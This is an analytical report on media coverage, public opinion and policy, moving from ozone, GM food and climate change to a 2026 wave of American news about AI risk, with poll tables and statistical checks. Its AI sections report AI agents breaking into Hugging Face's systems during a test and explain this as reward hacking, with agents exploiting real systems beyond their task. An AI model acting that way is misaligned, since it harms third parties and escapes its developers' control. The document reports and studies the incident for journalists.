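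Support for GM food fell in most EU countries between 1996 and 1999, according to the EU's own surveys. But the British wave of coverage can't have started the restrictions, which began before it. Austria banned a GM maize in February 1997, two months before more than 1.2 million Austrians signed a petition against genetic engineering, and the EU had stopped approving new GM crops by October 1998. Earlier coverage, campaigners and the loss of trust after BSE may all have contributed to both decisions.

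Many scientists thought these restrictions were unwarranted. A 2010 European Commission review of more than 130 research projects concluded that GM crops were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred ones. Some people supported restrictions for reasons that safety research doesn't address, such as dislike of corporate control over seeds or a wish to choose what they ate.

Like CFC spray cans, GM soya offered shoppers almost no obvious benefit, and retailers could replace it fairly cheaply. Politicians could therefore restrict either product without making voters give up anything they valued. This seems to have helped turn worry into policy in both cases, although scientists confirmed the danger only for CFCs. Coverage can therefore lead to action without being accurate.

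### How events and news reach legislators

A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that puts a problem on the public and political agenda. In *The Rise and (Relative) Decline of Global Warming as a Social Problem*, Ungar (1992) argues that scientists' warnings about the climate attracted little public attention until the drought of 1988. He thinks audiences listen to environmental claims mainly when a dramatic event accompanies them, and become less receptive as worry about the event fades.

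An event is more likely to change policy if someone has a proposal ready. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compares how Congress responded to different kinds of disaster. Earthquakes gave an organised community of scientists and engineers a chance to press for better research and preparation. Hurricanes also did great damage, but no comparable group pressed Congress for new policies. When the ozone hole appeared, diplomats were already negotiating, American law required regulation, and companies had substitutes in development. The 1988 drought gave Hansen's testimony a large audience, but coal and oil had no cheap replacement.

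News can also influence what legislators discuss when there has been no disaster. Walgrave and Van Aelst (2006), in *The Contingency of the Mass Media's Political Agenda Setting Power*, reviewed studies of this influence and found contradictory results: some studies had found strong effects, others weak ones or none. They argued that the strength of the effect depends on the issue, the outlet and the political situation, including whether an election is near. They also distinguished symbolic responses, such as a speech, from substantial ones, such as a law or a budget.

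Walgrave, Soroka and Nuytemans later studied the Belgian media, parliament and government through the 1990s. Newspapers influenced the political agenda more than television did, and parliament followed the media somewhat more than the government did. The effects were larger for crime and the environment than for foreign or economic policy. As with other time-series studies, events that influenced both journalists and politicians could explain part of the result.

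A researcher who measured only whether governments paid attention would count the early response to climate change as a success, missing the difference between symbolic and substantial action. In December 1988, six months after Hansen's testimony, the UN General Assembly called climate change a common concern of mankind. More than 180 countries later signed the Framework Convention of 1992, but it set no numerical limits on emissions, largely because the United States resisted them.

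### When public opinion influences policy

In *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (2003), the sociologist Paul Burstein reviewed the evidence on whether governments follow public opinion. He concluded that opinion substantially influences policy, more so when an issue is salient, and that this influence remains strong even after accounting for interest groups and political parties. If he is right, coverage may affect policy more by making an issue prominent than by persuading people to support a measure.

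Pielke cites a less encouraging review of American legislation by Burstein, which found that Congress acted in the direction the public supported in only about half of the cases with opinion data. Both findings can be true, because researchers have often studied famous issues, on which politicians have most reason to fear voters. Policy probably follows opinion even less closely on measures that pollsters never ask about.

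The later review also found that public opposition to an action influenced Congress much more than public support did. People who favour climate action in general can therefore lose to people who object to a particular cost. In 2018 the French government abandoned a planned fuel tax increase after weeks of protests, although most French people were worried about climate change.

*Quiet Politics and Business Power* (Pepper Culpepper, 2011) argues that businesses have more influence when few people are following the issue, based on a study of company takeover rules in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. On technical subjects that voters ignore, politicians rely on managers' expertise and have little to gain from opposing them. Lobbying becomes less effective once the subject is prominent and parties compete for votes on it.

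European ozone policy before 1985 fits this account well, since the public was indifferent and governments largely accepted what CFC producers wanted. American policy also fits, though less obviously. Pielke suggests that low public awareness may even have helped the negotiations by keeping them out of party politics. That could be true if the main companies already favoured regulation, but when companies oppose a measure, public inattention helps them block it.

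### Why climate policy lags behind support

In 1986 only about two in five Americans had heard or read about the greenhouse effect, according to the National Academies. Support for action on climate change is now broad. In 2024 the economist Peter Andre and his colleagues published a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries, in which 89 percent wanted their governments to do more. Vlasceanu and colleagues found 72 percent average support for a set of climate policies, and majority support in every country they studied.

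People support action in general more readily than they support a particular law. In an interview with the climate news site Carbon Brief (Evans (2024), *Why global support for climate action is ‘systematically underestimated’*), Andre and his colleagues warn that their results do not show support for specific proposals. People's views would also depend on whether a policy seemed fair and effective, and on who promoted it. In an American sample, though, people who wanted more action in general also tended to support a carbon tax and limits on power plants.

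The 1997 Kyoto Protocol on emissions had few of the advantages of the ozone treaty. Sunstein argues that American officials in both parties thought its costs to the country would exceed its benefits. The Senate had voted 95 to 0 against the kind of agreement that emerged from Kyoto. Daniel Magraw replied to Sunstein in 2008 that cost-benefit analysis is unreliable and that ozone depletion and climate change are too different for the comparison to explain much. Magraw's doubts about the method don't refute Sunstein's account of what officials believed, but they matter if those beliefs were wrong.

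The United States eventually passed a major climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. It relied mainly on subsidies for clean energy, which are much less visible to consumers than a tax on fuel. No Republican voted for it, and in 2025 a Republican Congress passed a bill that cut many of the subsidies. Hertsgaard (2025), in *Sleepwalking Through the Climate Emergency*, complains that while Congress was considering the bill, most news coverage dealt only with its effects on tax and immigration. Hertsgaard runs Covering Climate Now, which campaigns for more climate coverage, and he gives no count of stories. If he is right, many voters who supported clean energy would not have known that the bill affected it.

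### Whether people know how much support there is

People may also stay quiet because they think few others agree with them. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022), in *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, asked 6,119 Americans to estimate what share of the country was worried about climate change and what share supported particular policies. They compared their estimates with polls from the same year that described the policies in the same way. The last row of the table comes from the 125-country survey.

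| Question | Actual share | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Worried about climate change (US) | 66% | 43% |
| Supports a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies (US) | 67% | 37% |
| Supports wind and solar projects on public land (US) | 80% | 43% |
| Supports a Green New Deal (US) | 66% | 38% |
| Would give 1% of income to fight global warming (125 countries) | 69% | 43% |

Between 79 and 88 percent of the Americans guessed too low, depending on the question. Republicans' estimates were 5 to 12 points lower than Democrats', but on average even Democrats thought supporters were a minority. People were no better at judging opinion in their own state. Those who followed conservative news made larger errors even after the researchers accounted for their politics, though a single survey can't show that the news caused this.

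Some of the gap may come from people guessing, since many answers were near 50 or 25 percent. Anyone who guesses 50 percent will underestimate a large majority, but that doesn't explain why the averages were well below 50.

The polls may also overstate support. *Current surveys may underestimate climate change skepticism* describes list experiments in Germany and the United States. Participants say how many statements on a list they agree with but not which ones, so they can express scepticism without an interviewer knowing. Half of them see an additional statement about climate change, and the difference between the two groups' average counts shows what share agree with it. If ordinary polls miss some sceptics, the public's estimates of support are less wrong than they seem.

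In Evans's interview, Andre and his colleagues argue that correcting people's estimates of others' willingness to contribute could increase action, because people are "conditional cooperators", who contribute more when they expect others to. Suppose 69 people in a group of 100 would each pay 1 percent of their income if they thought most of the group would pay too. If they all guess that only 43 would pay, nobody pays, even though most of the group is willing.

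The survey only partly supports this. In 110 of the 125 countries, most people thought that fewer than half of their compatriots would contribute, yet in 114 countries a majority said they would contribute themselves. Many people were therefore willing to pay despite their pessimism about others, at least in a survey where saying yes cost them nothing. That pessimism might have a larger effect on whether they actually pay or speak up.

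*To create serious movement on climate change, we must dispel the myth of indifference* (Frantz, 2022) treats correcting this myth as necessary for serious progress, but the experimental evidence is more modest. In a separate study, Andre and his colleagues told some Americans how many of their fellow citizens were trying to fight global warming, and those people then gave somewhat more money to a climate charity. Vlasceanu and colleagues tested 11 approaches, one of which told participants how many people in their country considered climate change an emergency. None raised average policy support by more than 2.6 points out of 100.

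Telling legislators how much support a policy has may be more useful than telling the public. Sparkman and colleagues cite research in which many congressional staff underestimated how popular limits on carbon pollution were in their own districts. In 2008 the political scientists Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed New Mexico voters about a spending proposal, then sent half of the 70 members of the state's House of Representatives the results for their own districts. Those members were more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted. The study covered one vote on an ordinary budget question that no major industry was fighting, so the effect could be much smaller for a carbon tax. But it suggests that a local newspaper could influence a legislator by reporting opinion in the district, which a national poll does not measure.

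## What the AI coverage of 2026 did to public opinion

In the summer and autumn of 2026, the danger of losing control of AI became major news in the United States. Pollsters had been asking Americans about AI for years, so their results from before and after the coverage can show which answers changed.

### How the wave built up

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with little human help. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried it out. On 26 August METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported that about 700 agents were involved.

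Coxon then resigned from Anthropic on 8 September over the risk of extinction. Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with him. The Newsnight interview with Hinton and TIME's cover story came in the same weeks.

Polls from the spring or June are a baseline for the whole wave of coverage. A poll from late July could reflect a reaction to the break-in, but not to the resignation or the calls for a slowdown, which came in September.

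In a Reuters/Ipsos online poll of 1,277 American adults from 17 to 20 September, 69 percent said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Some of them probably overstated how closely they had followed it, as people often do. But even if only half of them really had, the story would have reached about a third of the country, far more than most single articles do. So if opinion barely changed, a lack of awareness of the warnings was not the reason.

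### Worry was already rising

Several polls recorded a large increase in worry about AI before the wave of coverage began. The table compares answers to the same question asked by the same pollster.

| Pollster and answer | Earlier | Last reading before the wave |
|---|---|---|
| Pew: more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37% in 2021, 50% in 2025 | 52% in June 2026 |
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 44% in April 2025 | 55% in March 2026 |
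| Quinnipiac: AI will reduce the number of jobs | 56% in April 2025 | 70% in March 2026 |
| Bentley-Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 31% in 2025 | Nearly 40% in 2026 |

Daily Kos' *Where do people fit into an AI future?* (2025) gives Pew's earlier results, and Tech Trenches' *Everyone Hates AI. Half of Them Use It* gives Pew's June 2026 result. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) and GovTech's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026) report Quinnipiac's results. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* describes the Bentley-Gallup survey, which came out in July.

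Gallup (2026) notes that attitudes toward AI had improved for two years before they cooled in 2026. Most of the change between 2025 and October 2026 had happened by the spring of 2026, so comparing polls from those two dates would overstate the effect of the wave of coverage.

### Whether people see AI as harmful

In the September poll, 39 percent said AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 percent in August. Reuters reported that this was the highest share since the pollster began asking the question in March. But a 3-point rise between two polls could easily be chance, because each poll interviews different people.

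Suppose both polls had 1,277 respondents, chosen at random. The margin of error for the difference between them is then:

1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64 ÷ 1,277 + 0.39 × 0.61 ÷ 1,277) = 0.038, or 3.8 points

Pollsters weight responses to match the population, which usually adds some error and would bring the margin of error on the change to roughly 4 points. The true change could therefore plausibly be anything from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 7. If opinion had not changed, two polls of this size would differ by 3 points or more about one time in eight.

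A larger August sample would not help much. Reuters/Ipsos interviewed 4,446 people in August 2025, according to The Daily Star's *US adults fear AI could steal jobs, Reuters poll shows*. With a sample that large in August 2026, the margin of error on the change would still be about 3 points, as big as the change. The pollster would need about 4,100 people in each poll to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise from 36 to 39 percent.

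That the September result was the highest since March is also weak evidence. If the pollster had asked the question monthly and opinion had not changed, the September result would still have had a one-in-seven chance of being the highest of the seven.

If the whole rise was real, the coverage caused it, and only the 69 percent who followed the news changed their views, the share of that group with a negative view would have risen by about 4 points. That would be a modest effect for several weeks of warnings that humanity might die out.

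Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found no rise in the share of respondents who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. The share was 53 percent, compared with 55 percent in March. If both polls had about 1,400 people, the result is consistent with anything from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of about 2, so a big increase since March is unlikely. However, opinion could have improved by early summer and then worsened again.

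By contrast, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll from 18 to 21 September, reports a rapid rise in concern. The questions may explain the difference. YouGov asked how serious the risks of AI are, and warnings about catastrophe could easily change someone's answer to that without changing what they expect from AI in their own daily life.

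The answers a poll offers can affect its results more than any change in opinion over time. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 57 percent called AI bad for society in an October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll. The difference between this and the 39 percent from September doesn't necessarily mean that opinion worsened sharply within weeks, because the positive share was also higher in October. In that poll, 42 percent called AI good for society, compared with 11 percent in September who saw a positive effect. Almost everyone in October chose a side, whereas half of the people in September did not.

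*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five, though many people chose a middle answer when one was offered, including 37 percent in Pew's survey.

News reports can also leave out the middle answer. The Reuters story says that everyone who did not call AI's effect positive or negative was unsure or gave no answer. But Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026) gives very similar figures, 35 percent negative and 10 percent positive, and says that a majority considered the effect mixed. If both reports describe the same question, about half of the country had a mixed opinion rather than none.

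### Whether people think AI could end humanity

A warning like Coxon's should have its clearest effect on the belief that AI could endanger humanity, but many Americans already held that belief. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (May 2023) reported a poll in which 61 percent believed AI could threaten civilisation. In October 2026, 62 percent told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could endanger humanity, roughly the same share as in August 2025. The 2023 question was worded differently, so the close match with 2026 may be partly coincidence.

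Other polls from the same weeks give very different figures because their questions measured different degrees of belief. Quinnipiac found 73 percent very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38 percent who were very concerned. In the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 2 percent could reasonably say that AI could endanger humanity, that they are concerned, and that the risk is not high.

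Even after the wave, more people worried about less exotic harms.

| Possible result of the growth of AI | See a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% |
| Many jobs disappear | 65% |
| People lose the ability to decide things without AI | 62% |
| Economic inequality grows | 54% |
| Humanity becomes extinct | 33% |

Hacking may have ranked first because of the Hugging Face break-in, but we would need answers to the same question from before July to know. Although the summer's biggest AI story was about agents acting without permission, Quinnipiac's respondents were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity (52 percent) than about AI agents doing so by themselves (33 percent).

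These results fit Hoes and Gilardi's finding that reading about extinction does not make people forget AI's present harms.

### Whether AI is moving too fast

In July 2023, 72 percent of American voters already preferred slowing AI development, according to a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation. Pollsters have since tended to ask whether AI is developing too fast.

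| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January 2026 | 59% | 33% | 6% |
| YouGov, 9–11 May 2026 | 71% | 27% | 2% |
| YouGov, 25–27 July 2026 | 63% | 24% | 2% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% |

The figures come from RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), YouGov (2026) for May, YouGov for July, and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

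In the first ten days or so after the break-in became public, it seems not to have changed opinion on whether AI was moving too fast. Among people who gave an opinion in July, 71 percent said too fast, 27 percent about right and 2 percent too slow, exactly as in May. The share of all respondents who said too fast fell by 8 points, but the July answers add up to only 89 percent, compared with 100 percent in May, so about 11 percent in July were probably unsure.

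September's 64 percent does not suggest a surge, but it came from a different pollster, so it is only weak evidence about opinion in the later part of the wave.

The September polls on slowing down AI can be reconciled, because people can agree to a temporary stop with a stated purpose and still reject a permanent one. Reuters/Ipsos found that 55 percent thought a slowdown would be a good thing and 13 percent a bad thing, while nearly a third had no view. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 47 percent chose slowing down while another 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few of the 2,051 adults YouGov polled from 16 to 18 September wanted to stop AI completely.

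Most people in the CBS poll wanted AI development to slow down, but most also said the United States needed to develop AI faster than China. When Reuters/Ipsos made people choose, 73 percent said safe and responsible development mattered more, and 23 percent said staying ahead of the world did. The preference for caution predates 2026. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that eight in ten of the 1,001 registered voters polled in December 2025 preferred a careful approach over rapid development that would keep the country ahead of rivals like China.

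Support for rules was just as broad. Quinnipiac found that 86 percent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 percent were opposed. In a 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, 73 percent had favoured slow, heavily regulated development (Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*). With so many people already in favour, the coverage had few opponents left to persuade, though it could still have made supporters care more.

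### Whether AI became a priority

In an exit poll from the 3 November congressional election, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report a similar result from NBC and say voters seem to have given lawmakers a mandate to act on AI.

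The question is too weak to support that reading, because it named the issue and let voters call any number of issues major. Gallup's question about the most important problem is a harder test, because people have to think of AI themselves. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most important issue. American networks have usually shared their exit polls, so these reports may all describe one survey.

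The question also combined AI with data centres, so a voter angry about a noisy data centre nearby would give the same answer as one who feared extinction. Local votes suggest the first kind of voter was common. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, writes that campaigns to restrict data centres were mainly about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. By his account about 33 of roughly 45 measures passed, while Crowell & Moring put the number above 40.

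These votes are still better evidence of salience than an opinion poll, because people acted on their views. But their link to the news about rogue agents is weak. In a March Quinnipiac poll, 65 percent opposed building an AI data centre in their community, and the most common reason was electricity costs (Texas Scorecard, *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction*, 2026).

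### Whether the parties divided

Democrats were more worried about AI than Republicans both before and after the wave.

| Poll in 2026 | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, April | Unfavourable opinion of AI | 61% | 47% at most |
| YouGov, May | AI is moving too fast | 77% | 68% |
| YouGov, July | AI is moving too fast | 68% | 56% |
| AP-NORC, September | AI is moving too fast | About 75% | About 50% |
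| YouGov, September | The risks are very serious | 53% | 29% |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, October | AI is bad for society | 63% | 47% |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, October | High risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% |

The gap between the parties on the pace of AI was 9 points in May, 12 in July and about 25 in September. The first two figures come from YouGov and the third from AP-NORC, so together they are weak evidence of a rapid split. The change between the two YouGov polls is far too small to distinguish from chance. The Economist/YouGov (2026) interviewed 1,549 people in May with a margin of error of 3.5 points, and the margin for each party's supporters is considerably larger.

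The partisan gap in general opinion of AI appears to have changed less. Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* reported that 53 percent of Republicans had a favourable view of AI in April, so the gap between the parties on unfavourable views was already at least 14 points. In October, the gap on whether AI is bad for society was 16 points. CBS News found in September that views of AI did not closely follow party. The parties may have moved apart somewhat on how fast AI should develop, but these polls do not establish that they did.

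Republicans were also hearing conflicting cues. President Trump called the warnings a hoax and opposed slowing down. But his close ally Steve Bannon wanted federal action, as did Republican senators John Kennedy and Josh Hawley, who each had an AI safety bill. The climate warnings Republicans heard in 2007, by contrast, came largely from Gore.

Neither party had yet established itself as the one to trust on AI. AP-NORC found that about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on the issue, and only about half of each party's supporters thought their own side would handle it better. Disapproval of Trump's handling of AI stood at 67 percent. If he keeps calling the danger a hoax while Democrats campaign on it, Republican and Democratic voters could divide over AI as they did over climate change.

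### Coverage, events and other worries

Three other things could have produced the same polls: the events themselves, fear of losing work, and local disputes over data centres.

Almost nobody outside the two companies experienced the break-in directly, so it could hardly have affected national opinion without news reports. That makes its effect difficult to separate from the effect of its coverage. It is more useful to ask whether heavier coverage of it would have changed more minds. To find out, a researcher would need to compare people who saw different amounts of coverage but otherwise had similar views.

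Job fears also come from outside the news, since people see layoffs where they work. In a June Reuters/Ipsos poll, 53 percent of Americans worried that AI could put someone in their household out of work (The Star, *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out*, 2026). The poll followed a series of AI-related job cuts, including the software firm Intuit's plan to lay off 17 percent of its staff.

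Fear that AI will take jobs probably affects opinions about its other risks. CBS News found that people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about the technology in other ways. This fear could explain much of the rise in worry before the wave of coverage, although general pessimism about AI might also make people expect job losses.

The timing of layoffs helps a little to separate the causes. The consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the reasons employers give for job cuts. According to Tech Trenches, AI led the list through the spring and summer, and employers blamed it for 121,401 cuts by the end of October, but for 1,265 in October itself, the lowest monthly total of the year. If worry about AI stayed high through the autumn while these cuts stayed low, current layoffs would be a less likely explanation for it. But people may keep fearing for their jobs long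 after the announcements stop, and employers may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

Surveying the same people repeatedly would help more. If those who followed the September news and those who didn't had been equally worried in June, but the followers then became more worried than the others, the coverage would be a plausible cause. Comparing the 69 percent who followed the news with everyone else can't establish this without earlier answers from both groups, because people who were already worried may have paid more attention.

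The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides a good national baseline. The centre surveyed 1,330 American adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July, asking many of the same questions both times. The second round ended on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, so nearly all of it came before the wave of coverage. A third round with the same questions could show how far opinion moved afterwards, though not whether the coverage caused the change.

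Some of the warnings also came from leaders of AI companies, in whom 74 percent of respondents to a Quinnipiac poll had little or no trust. Some people may therefore have dismissed the warnings from Amodei and Altman. Others may have found them more believable because they went against the companies' interest in selling AI. The national polls cannot test this, but a survey experiment could do so by attributing the same warning to different speakers.

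### What governments did by December

The Trump administration's main response was a voluntary accord on AI, which Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed on 29 September, less than three weeks after Amodei's essay. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes measures such as internal and external auditors to assess safety. The accord was more symbolic than substantial because no law compels the companies to keep their promises.

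Public opinion may not have had much to do with the accord. The companies' own leaders had asked for more oversight, and Trump preferred what he called "self-policing". In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, most Americans wanted something firmer, with federal officials playing a major role in setting safety standards.

Congress had little time to respond. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, lists three Senate proposals in mid-September, none of them close to a vote:

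- Kennedy's bill for a "kill switch" to shut AI systems down
- a ban on superintelligence from Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats
- Hawley's AI safety bill

*Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 16 September that the chance to act before the election had essentially gone. The House was in recess until November.

Sanders and the House Democrat Greg Casar proposed their ban a week later, along with a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Landes writes that the bill would also pause work on systems trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations until a federal safety review was in place. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

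The election gave Democrats at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, starting in January 2027. Lau and colleagues report that members of both parties formed an AI safety caucus in the House in November. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to require more incident reporting, along with audits when AI systems help build their successors. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes.

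By early December, lawmakers had not settled which ideas could become law or whether federal rules should override state rules. Trump can also veto a bill, and Democrats lack the two-thirds majorities needed to overrule him without Republican votes.

Some of this activity started before the wave. In June, Obernolte introduced a bill on the most advanced AI systems, and by April New York had finalised the RAISE Act, its own law for developers of such systems. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, so people could easily mistake it for a response to the events of the summer. Lau and colleagues expect states to move faster than Congress, partly because Democrats took full control of six more state governments.

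Nat Purser, whose organisation supports compulsory audits of AI developers, told the Associated Press that she was more hopeful about federal rules than a year earlier. She credited a more engaged public and pressure from new state laws. Coverage could plausibly affect policy by making the public more engaged, even if few people changed their minds, though Purser also has an interest in making a deal sound possible.

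Legislation on data centres moved further through Congress than legislation on AI safety. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits that would also protect households from some of the electricity costs of data centres. The Senate had not yet voted on passing it, but the proposed ban on superintelligence was still in committee. People can see a data centre from the road and see its cost on their electricity bills, and senators could help them without deciding whether AI might one day escape human control.

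## Which lessons of climate reporting hold for AI

Differences between climate change and AI affect which methods of climate journalism will work for AI. Reporters can photograph a flooded street or a data centre, but not a future in which AI has escaped human control. Advice that relies on settled science also needs changing for AI, because researchers disagree about it.

### How the two subjects compare

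The table compares climate change with the possible loss of control over advanced AI. Other harms from AI, such as fake images, are easier to document.

| Feature | Climate change | Losing control of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Expert agreement | Nearly all climate scientists agree on the cause | Researchers disagree widely about the danger |
| Record that anyone can check | Public measurements of temperature and carbon dioxide | Test results, many of them unpublished |
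| Speed | Decades | New models within months |
| Who holds the evidence | Mostly universities and public agencies | Mostly the companies that build the systems |
| Visible harm | Heat waves, floods and fires | Break-ins by AI agents, but no catastrophe |
| Remedies | Solar power and electric cars already work | Audits and limits on development, mostly unproven |
| US parties | Voters are far apart | Democrats worry more, but neither party has won voters' trust |

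In *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, a 2023 essay in Second Thoughts, Steve Newman points out that both problems have one underlying cause that produces many kinds of harm. Greenhouse gases drive both heat waves and rising seas, while growing AI capabilities could drive both job losses and a loss of control. But he thinks nobody can measure AI's capabilities objectively, let alone its risks, the way scientists can measure global warming. He also expects progress on AI risks to be hard to show, because another year without an AI disaster doesn't make a story the way a new wind farm does.

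Climate change and AI also differ in who would have to change. *Notes from the other existential risk*, a 2026 essay by a climate campaigner, contrasts billions of emitters with a handful of leading AI companies. In this respect AI looks more like the ozone problem. But CFCs had substitutes, and the campaigner notes that people say AI could cure cancer, a claim nobody made for fossil fuels. A reporter covering a proposal to slow AI down therefore has to describe the benefits people might lose as well as the danger they might avoid.

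*Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2026) argues that climate change is a real threat and an AI catastrophe is speculation. It says that nobody knows how to build artificial general intelligence, and that there is no evidence AI systems will soon work it out for themselves. It concludes that any rational estimate of the chance of catastrophe should be minuscule. This doesn't follow, because people who don't know what it would take to build such a system can't know that it is far away. The argument is a better reason for reporters not to call AI "the new climate change", since the comparison makes a forecast sound more like a measurement.

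The comparison could also divide readers by party. Harlan, in *هل تفوّق الذكاء الاصطناعي على التغير المناخي في تهديد البشرية بالفناء؟*, an Arabic translation of a New York Times article, reports that President Trump dismissed the AI warnings as coming from the people who had predicted that climate change would end the world. The Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom* makes the same accusation. In The American Conservative's *Will AI Kill Us All?*, a columnist says that climate predictions made him sceptical of such warnings, but he thinks some AI scenarios are far more likely to end civilisation than car emissions are. A headline comparing the two might lose readers like him, who are willing to consider AI separately. Two opinion pieces can't show how common such readers are, but research on party cues in climate news suggests that the risk of dividing readers is real.

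### Explaining the mechanism

Katherine Bagley, editor in chief of Grist, says in Columbia Journalism Review's *How should we cover the climate story?* that much climate coverage wrongly assumes readers know what is happening and accept the science. Ranney and Clark's short explanation of the greenhouse effect taught people a lot but changed their acceptance of warming only slightly.

An AI story could explain why an agent would attack a company without being told to. Developers often train AI systems by rewarding results they can score, so a system can learn to get a high score in a way its developers did not intend. Researchers call this reward hacking, and Hattiangadi and colleagues attribute the Hugging Face break-in to it. By their account, OpenAI trained its models to be highly persistent, removed many safeguards and left the models running for weeks with inadequate supervision. When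 the models faced test tasks that seemed impossible, they exploited real weaknesses outside the test.

Hattiangadi and colleagues object to reports that the agents had "gone rogue", because the phrase suggests intentions and shifts responsibility away from OpenAI. A reporter can avoid the phrase without finding their explanation reassuring, because a system with no intentions can do great damage, and a more capable one might do more under the same conditions.

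Explaining AI is also harder than explaining the greenhouse effect, because nobody fully understands how the systems work. *Existential Risks in an Age of Science* (Schliesser, 2026) uses the term "Humphreys opacity" for a process whose steps the responsible person cannot follow in time to act. A reporter can describe how a company trained an agent, but the developers may not know why it took a particular step. The reporter should say so, or readers may think the developers understand and control their system better than they do.

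### Stating the weight of expert opinion

Climate reporters can reduce the distortion from quoting a dissenter by saying what most scientists think. Reporters covering AI have to describe a spread of estimates instead, and estimates are easy to repeat without their context. *Our house is on fire*, by Bhattacharya and Bera, told readers of their climate newsletter that there was apparently a 10–25 percent chance of AI destabilising civilisation, or even ending human life, in about a decade. It called the figures mathematically unscientific but worth taking seriously. Its opening paragraph does not say who made the estimate, so readers can't tell whether it came from a survey or from a few alarmed individuals.

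Reporters need to take similar care with dates. *Notes from the other existential risk* describes how many people came to see 1.5°C of warming as a cliff edge, although the science never supported that view. When 2024 became the first full year above that level, campaigners had to explain that the cause was not lost. Predictions of when artificial general intelligence will arrive could cause the same trouble. A reporter who writes that a researcher expects it by 2028 should add how confident the researcher is and what others expect. Otherwise, if 2028 passes without it, readers may conclude that the whole concern was false.

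### Giving uncertainty in numbers

Journalists often leave out uncertainty because they fear it will make readers distrust the facts. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether it does in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth experiment on the BBC News website with 1,531.

In the first experiment, participants read about British unemployment, tigers in India or global temperature. Some saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower. The table combines the four online experiments and gives the effects in standard deviations relative to people who saw only the figure.

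| Measure | Numerical range | Statement in words |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the figure seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the figure | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

A vague sentence reduced trust in the figure more than three times as much as a range did. Adding the word "estimated" did not reduce trust, but it also did not make people notice any uncertainty. In an experiment on migration statistics, people responded to the uncertainty in the same way whether their attitudes to immigration were positive or negative.

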